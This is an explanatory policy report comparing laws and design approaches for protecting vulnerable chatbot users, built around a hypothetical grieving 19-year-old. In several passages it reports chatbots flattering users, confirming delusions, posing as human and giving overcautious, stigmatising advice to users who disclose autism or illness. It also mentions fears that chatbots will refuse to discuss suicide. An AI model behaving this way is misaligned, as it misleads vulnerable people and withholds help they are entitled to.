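President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to override state AI laws, as reported in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, threatened some federal funding and asked officials to draft a bill for Congress. Earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

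The order said the draft bill should leave states' child safety protections in place. JCOTS found that several states had concentrated on minors because of this exemption. A legislator who wants to protect adults with delusions therefore has a reason to write a law about children instead, regardless of the evidence about who is harmed. Both Senate bills would preserve more protective state laws, although Nhando notes that the clause in the CHATBOT Act may apply only to lawsuits brought under that act.

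### Court challenges to age checks

As of October 30, 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no court decision on S9051B. Cases about other websites give some idea of the arguments judges will hear.

The strongest precedent for age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults is incidental, so the law didn't have to pass the strictest constitutional test. The ruling should help states defend age checks for erotic chatbots. It helps less with a law like New York's, which requires adults to pass a check even for non-sexual uses, such as getting a chatbot's opinion of an essay.

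Courts have disagreed about age-based restrictions outside pornography. In 2025, federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors to use social media, while an appeals court allowed Florida to enforce its own restrictions during a legal challenge. That December, a judge temporarily blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to verify ages, and compared it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door.

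NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged California's 2024 social media law. The case could directly affect SB 1119, which borrows that law's standard for deciding who is a minor. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of the 2024 law stand for now, but found it too early to judge the age checks because the state had not yet written the detailed rules. Those rules were due by the end of 2026. Once they are final, NetChoice could challenge the age checks again.

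Companies may also argue that chatbot replies are protected speech. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son declined to accept this argument at that early stage. The case moved towards a settlement, so no higher court has reviewed the question in that case. The question is especially important for New York, whose law bars chatbots from writing particular things, such as opinions and flattery. California's daily time limit is easier to defend as a rule about design.

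### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule about vulnerability. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

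"Age" includes old age, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat lasting mental impairments as disabilities. A chatbot that persuaded a man with dementia to hand over his savings could therefore break the law even if its maker didn't intend that. A person in a first episode of psychosis is a harder case, because she may have no diagnosis and her condition may not last. The guidelines exclude grievances and loneliness from the "social or economic situation" category because anybody can experience them. By the same reasoning, bereavement alone probably wouldn't count.

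The act also bans harmful manipulation and deception of people in general, and since August 2026 it has required companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. None of these rules requires a company to look for users in danger or help them, so a company whose chatbot fails to detect that a user is suicidal may not have violated the ban.

### China

China's public draft rules on humanlike AI services, released in December 2025, would have required services to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user clearly stated an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Services would also have had to remind every user to pause after two hours of continuous use.

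Minors would have a special mode and need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Services would also have to identify probable minors, switch them to that mode and let them appeal the switch.

China's draft was unusual in using old age, as well as youth, as a substitute for vulnerability. Services would have to help older users name an emergency contact, and notify that person if the service found a danger to the user's life, health or property. The draft would also ban services from imitating an older user's relatives. The ban would protect a confused widow from believing her husband was alive, but it would also deny a griefbot to a healthy 70-year-old who wanted one.

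China adopted final rules in 2026, and these may differ from the draft on any of these points.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. It covers chatbots that let users share content with each other, search the web or generate pornography, and the act requires strong age checks for pornography. Many private conversations with chatbots fell outside it. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is illegal in Britain whatever the victim's age, so the change would protect adults as well as children. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that agrees with someone's delusion, because that isn't a crime.

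Australia has concentrated on minors. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require providers of companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual content and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, if necessary by checking users' ages. The eSafety Commissioner can enforce the codes with penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

### Psychosis, grief and cognitive decline

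Adults not covered by these laws can still rely on general ones. Levy reported that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The families of adults who died have also sued under ordinary liability law. But such suits usually begin after the harm, and they give a company no advance rule for how to treat a user who is becoming deluded.

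The British and Australian rules do not specifically address psychosis, grief or cognitive decline. In the table, "until age check" means a protection ends once a company confirms that the user is an adult.

| Law | Minors | Suicide risk at any age | All users | Psychosis | Grief | Cognitive decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Extra duties if age is known, repealed from 2027 | Crisis referral | AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled | None | None | None |
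| California SB 1119 | Extensive duties, mostly from July 2027 | Nothing new for adults | Age check or child protections | None | None | None |
| New York companion law | Same as adults | Detection and crisis referral | AI notice every three hours | None | None | None |
| New York S9051B | Twelve features barred | Ban on promoting suicide, until age check | Same twelve features barred, until age check | Ban on flattery, until age check | Griefbots barred, until age check | Ban on posing as human, until age check |
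| EU AI Act | Ban on exploiting age | No crisis duty | AI notice and ban on harmful manipulation | Ban on exploiting disability, if the illness counts as one | Probably none | Ban on exploiting age or disability |
| China's 2025 draft | Special mode and guardian's consent | Human takes over the conversation | Reminder after two hours | Intervention for extreme emotions or addiction | No imitations of an older user's relatives | Emergency contact for older users |

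## Should protection depend on age, on signs of risk, or apply to everyone?

The best answer depends on the protection. A rule against confirming delusions can cover everyone, because hardly anyone benefits from having one confirmed. A ban on romantic role-play suits users below a certain age, and a chatbot should message a user's relative only when there are signs of danger. People who argue about chatbots often apply one principle to all of these measures, commonly protecting minors, leaving adults free, responding to vulnerability, or protecting everyone by default.

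An imaginary user, Hannah, shows how these three approaches differ. She is 19, and her father died two months ago. Most nights she asks a chatbot to write to her as he would have, which comforts her. After several weeks of poor sleep, she starts to wonder whether some of the messages really come from him.

### Draw a line at 18

The case for an age limit begins with brain development. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Mitch Prinstein attributes teenagers' hunger for approval and weak self-control to parts of the brain maturing at different times. The regions that drive the craving for attention mature quickly at puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, does not fully mature until the mid-twenties. Teenagers therefore find it harder to walk away from a chatbot's constant praise. That praise can also start a cycle in which a teenager who finds people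 difficult turns to a chatbot, gets less practice with people and finds them harder still.

Over thousands of ordinary conversations, a child may learn what to expect from a relationship before being able to question it. A detector of risk signals could easily miss this kind of harm because no single conversation looks dangerous, so the child's age may be the only sign of risk available to the service. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) generally oppose sorting users into vulnerable groups but consider age indispensable for protecting minors.

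Restricting minors also takes away less freedom than restricting adults would, since the law already leaves many of minors' decisions to parents. Age limits are also fairly easy to enforce. A regulator can open an account as a 15-year-old and see whether the chatbot flirts, but would find it much harder to prove that a company had neglected someone's "vulnerability".

The main objection to a cutoff at 18 is that it is a poor proxy for risk. Prinstein himself defines adolescence as lasting from about age 10 to 25, and first episodes of psychosis are most common at about age 20. Defenders of the cutoff can reply that every legal age limit is arbitrary for people close to it. Restricting everyone until 25 would treat people who can vote, marry and sign contracts as children.

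That is a good reason to let Hannah make her own choices, but not to remove her protections on her birthday. A company could leave them on at 18 until the user turns them off. Turning them off would take a confident young adult a minute in the settings, and the company would need no new age check because the service was already treating the user as a minor. OpenAI instead turns the teen protections off when it moves a user to the adult version.

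A strict age limit does not protect Hannah, either while she is grieving or once she begins to lose touch with reality. If her father had died when she was 17, a teen mode might have alerted a parent whose account was linked to hers if she talked about self-harm, but probably not if she came to believe that her father was writing to her.

### Let adults decide for themselves

Altman summarised OpenAI's approach as "treat our adult users like adults". He thinks ChatGPT should flirt with adults who ask it to, and should help them write a story that depicts a suicide. He also wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with a doctor or lawyer.

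In *The case for treating adults as adults*, the American free speech group FIRE opposes lawsuits that would make companies pay when adults suffer delusions or distress after long chats. It argues that if these suits succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might trigger their most vulnerable users, and will treat everyone as though they were on suicide watch. Courts have long refused to hold musicians and broadcasters liable for the psychological effects of their speech. FIRE believes that the same protection should cover chatbots and that adults should be free to be wrong.

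*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes a way for adults to avoid age checks. Parents could flag a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users from that content, while adults would not have to prove their age. The weakness is that a child whose parents never set the flag would be treated as an adult.

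Restrictions might even lead to deaths. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Omary and Huddleston (2026) point out in *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* that about half of Americans with a diagnosable mental health condition never seek professional help. In one survey, more than 90% of the young people who had used a chatbot for mental health support found it helpful. In a study of just over 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had saved them from suicide. Omary and Huddleston fear that companies facing fines of $100,000 per violation would block their chatbots from discussing suicide rather than improve how the chatbots discuss it.

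These figures make it plausible that chatbots help many people, but they can't show how many lives chatbots save, because nobody knows what those 30 users would have done otherwise. Omary and Huddleston's other evidence is weaker. They note that the US suicide rate levelled off and fell slightly after 2018 while generative AI spread, but ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, and national figures are too coarse to reveal its effect. If chatbots caused 500 extra American suicides a year, the total of about 49,000 would rise by about 1%, which ordinary year-to-year changes could hide.

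This position is harder to defend when a person is losing touch with reality, because that person may be unable to use the freedom it protects. FIRE stresses that a human decides what to ask a chatbot and which replies to keep, but psychosis damages the judgment those decisions require. Unlike a song, which stays the same however the listener interprets it, a chatbot can also adapt each reply to a growing delusion.

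Defenders of adult freedom can answer that most people with a mental illness can still make their own decisions, and that doctors and courts should presume so until they have evidence otherwise. They can also accept exceptions for emergencies, as Altman's plan does by allowing automated monitoring and human review when someone's life is at risk. OpenAI has also limited adult freedom for other reasons. It shelved its erotic mode after staff and investors joined its advisers in opposing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

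This approach works well for Hannah at first, because she can keep a source of comfort without explaining herself to anybody. But her belief could then grow for weeks without any threat to life, and an exception for emergencies would come too late. FIRE's argument is about what the law may compel, so a company can still train its chatbot to stop agreeing with her without restricting anyone's right to speak.

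### Treat vulnerability as something that changes

Hannah's age stays the same while her condition gets worse. The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose, and warns against using it as a fixed label for a group. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts Luna's example of a woman who is vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits reproductive rights, not merely because she is a woman. Poverty and illiteracy add further layers.

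*Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains two more parts of the theory. A trigger is a condition that turns a possible harm into an actual one, and some layers have cascading effects that make other layers worse. Hannah's bereavement is one layer, and living away from home might be another. Poor sleep could be the trigger. If it also makes her miss classes, she will see fewer people who might question what she has come to believe.

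Some evidence for this picture comes from how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, found that severe vulnerability often involved several burdens at once. People with strong support appeared more often than people whose support had collapsed, so a safeguard that detected only isolated users would miss many people in trouble.

Legal scholars have developed a similar idea for online shopping and advertising. A 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices gives extra protection to consumers who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Natali Helberger and others have argued that this list is too narrow for digital markets, where a company can use personal data to learn when a particular customer is easiest to influence. On this view, anyone can be digitally vulnerable, partly because of how products are designed. One example is a chatbot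 that remembers everything Hannah has told it about her father.

Lists of vulnerable groups can also keep growing, and lawmakers are already adding to them. US Senator Mark Kelly has introduced a Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum welcomed. The groups overlap, too. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is mourning a spouse. If older, ill and isolated people each have separate rules, it is unclear which should apply. Applying the strictest would restrict people most when they have several problems at once.

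### Graded protection without a diagnosis

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose that companion services, which already adjust their characters and settings for younger users, make similar adjustments for anyone who seems to be at risk. The services could do this without verifying a diagnosis or keeping a lasting psychological profile. They could let users choose a reason for joining, such as company or practice at conversation, and also watch for signs that a conversation was becoming risky. They would then show fewer high-risk characters and more mentors and supportive friends.

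The proposal comes from a study of 102 adults in Australia who had used companion chatbots before. Participants talked to role-play characters for seven days, then stopped for seven. Deng and colleagues sorted them into four groups by depression, loneliness and social anxiety, and 45 fell into the three more distressed groups. Mentor and supportive-friend characters improved mood in every group. Romantic characters seemed to lower it slightly in the most distressed group, though that result could be due to chance.

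Among the ten people with mild distress, depression scores fell during the week of chatting and rose again afterwards. Deng and colleagues treat this as a warning about what happens when people stop, but it has weak statistical support. They report a Z of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.04 for the rise, but that Z normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which would be much weaker evidence of a real change. The study also had no comparison group, and it excluded people who had serious mental health conditions or were in psychiatric treatment.

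In this study, a moderation filter flagged 24% of the healthiest group's exchanges, compared with 6% to 11% in the other groups, mostly for violence and harassment. Much of the flagged content may have been harmless fiction, since the characters came from games, films and comics. A service that used the number of flags to find vulnerable people would often pick the wrong ones.

Under a well-designed version of this approach, Hannah could keep receiving the letters during ordinary grief. When she began to ask whether her father was really writing them, the chatbot would drop the role, ask how she was sleeping and encourage her to talk to someone who knew him. This is the only one of the four approaches designed to detect that change, but its detector could miss it.

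### Stigma, paternalism and discrimination

A system that looks for vulnerable people may treat them worse when it finds them. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how the label "vulnerable" has led to stigma and overprotection for people with mental illness. Researchers have excluded them from studies to protect them, so less is known about how to help them. Deng and colleagues' exclusions have the same effect, however sensible they were for the participants.

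Chatbots can change their advice when they learn about a user's condition. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two courses of action, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest. They generated 345,000 responses and compared the advice when the user did and didn't mention being autistic. When the user mentioned it, the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance.

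Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found this caution supportive, while others called it infantilising or worried that it would keep people from the social life they wanted. Autism is not a mental illness, and these were older models, but the same thing could easily happen with psychiatric diagnoses. A Stanford study found that chatbots expressed stigma towards people with such diagnoses, according to Mad in America's *Stanford Researchers*. A model that knows Hannah has been in hospital might start treating every plan she makes as a symptom.

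In *As AI Companions Reshape Teen Life, Neurodivergent Youth Deserve a Voice*, Weinberger (2025) draws on his experience as an autistic policy researcher to object to automatic red flags. Companion chatbots can help people like him rehearse job interviews and hard conversations, but a red flag can feel like a punishment and make users think they have broken the rules. An alert to a parent might also reveal a teenager's sexual orientation or gender identity.

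In a crisis, Weinberger thinks a chatbot should slow down, use simpler language and offer to connect the user immediately to a human helpline, passing on only what the user agrees to share. He also wants companies to pay young and neurodivergent people to advise them and test long conversations, under the disability rights slogan "Nothing about us without us". The Autistic Self Advocacy Network criticized a US mental health bill on similar grounds, saying lawmakers had written it without significant participation by people with mental health disabilities.

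Xu and colleagues offer the best reply to these objections: a chatbot should respond to the situation rather than classify the person. It shouldn't confirm a man's belief in a plot whether or not he has schizophrenia, so it doesn't need a diagnosis. Its assessment should expire when the situation changes, and the user should be able to dispute it. The response should be proportionate and easy to reverse.

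Two of these rules are harder to follow than they sound. Xu and colleagues say that unhealthy attachment becomes visible only over many conversations, but they don't want a service to keep a record that it judged someone to be at risk. The service could instead store a few facts for a limited time, such as that a user has chatted past 3 a.m. for ten nights. The right to dispute an assessment is also hard to apply when someone is deluded and sure that he is well. Hannah should be able to refuse advice about sleep and get on with her coursework, but her objection shouldn't lead the chatbot to say that her father is alive.

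### Fix the product for everyone

If a chatbot's agreeing with delusions is a defect, the simplest remedy is to fix the defect for all users. EPIC, an American privacy group, compares harmful chatbots to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that doesn't open. Carmakers repair faulty airbags for every driver, not just fragile ones. EPIC and two other groups have written a model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill, that would set standards for holding companies liable when their chatbots injure people of any age. It adds some protections for minors, including a ban on training chatbots with their data.

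A universal rule also covers people whichever chatbot they use for help. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* points out that an Illinois law bans chatbots designed for therapy, but many people use general-purpose ones when they are alone and emotionally vulnerable.

FIRE and EPIC disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is speech or part of a product. A possible compromise is to distinguish what the user asked for from how the model tends to behave. Someone who requests a horror story has chosen its content. Hannah asked for letters in her father's style, but not for a chatbot that would agree with anything she came to believe about them.

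The usual objection to universal safeguards is that they make chatbots worse for people who don't need protection. Altman admitted that tighter rules had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) calls one-size-fits-all safeguards ineffective because the danger depends on the user and the context. Xu and colleagues add that removing warm language from every reply would deprive lonely people of comfort and might not help, since a cold chatbot can also keep someone talking all night.

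These are good arguments against making all chatbots timid or cold, but much weaker arguments against making them accurate. A model can be friendly, discuss suicide and write fiction without telling users that their neighbours are spying on them. The improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 suggests that companies can remove much of this behaviour by changing the model.

People might also leave for less careful services. Fortune (2025) described strong demand for companion chatbots, including a highly sexualised character that xAI had added to Grok. Some rough arithmetic shows how many users would have to leave to cancel out the benefit of a new rule. Suppose the rule reduces the risk for those who stay by a fraction r, and the alternatives are k times as risky as the original service was before the rule. Total harm falls if the share of users who leave is below

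r ÷ (k − 1 + r).

If a rule halves a chatbot's risk and the alternatives are twice as risky as the chatbot was before the rule, the rule reduces overall risk only if fewer than a third of users leave for those alternatives. If the alternatives are five times as risky, the threshold is about 11%. The true threshold is probably lower, because the people most attached to a chatbot may be the most at risk and the most likely to leave. Age limits have the same problem, since teenagers can leave too.

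For Hannah, a narrow universal rule works quite well. The chatbot can write in her father's voice but never tell her that he is really there. A broad rule against imitating the dead would take away this comfort before she had shown any sign of illness. Neither rule would get someone to check on her in person if she became suicidal.

### Matching each measure to a principle

Companies and lawmakers can combine the four positions by choosing a different basis for each measure.

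| Measure | When it should apply | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never confirming a delusion or sincerely claiming to be human | Always | Users lose little, and nobody has to be identified |
| No romantic role-play | Under 18 | The harm may not show in any one conversation |
| No training on private chats | Under 18, and for adults who haven't consented | Most minors can't give informed consent |
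| Crisis line | When a user of any age mentions suicidal thoughts | A mistake costs very little |
| Pausing a role or suggesting sleep | While there are risk signals | The need can pass |
| Limits on time and memory | By default under 18, and by choice for adults | Adults can judge what helps them |
| Message to a parent | Under 18, with signs of serious danger | Parents are already responsible for the child |
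| Message to a friend or relative | With signs of serious danger, if the adult chose the contact earlier | The adult decides who may know |

When a safeguard depends on both age and risk, a user's age can change how much evidence of risk the service needs before it acts. Xu and colleagues describe group membership as a "prior" that raises the level of protection but doesn't determine the response by itself. In the earlier illustration, messaging a relative was justified if at least 20% of such flags were right. For a 14-year-old, a company might lower that threshold to 10% for contacting a parent, because the parent has a duty to help and the child has fewer other sources of support. Weinberger's warning still applies, so the message should describe the danger and include nothing else the child has said.

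Some of these measures suit legislation better than others. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot flirts with a 15-year-old or claims to be human, so a law can ban both fairly clearly. Defining in a statute when a chatbot should stop playing someone's father is much harder. Lawmakers could instead require companies to publish their criteria for such decisions and let independent researchers test them. People who have experienced psychosis or suicidal thoughts could help design the tests.

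Under this combination, Hannah could keep her letters as long as she treated them only as letters. If she had used the service at 17, some of her teen protections would still be on unless she had turned them off. When she asked whether her father was writing to her, the chatbot would gently say no and stop playing him for a few days. She could dispute that decision and would still have help with everything else. If she talked about suicide, the service would give her a crisis line at once and could alert a friend she had named. She might still open another app that night and ask it to play her father.
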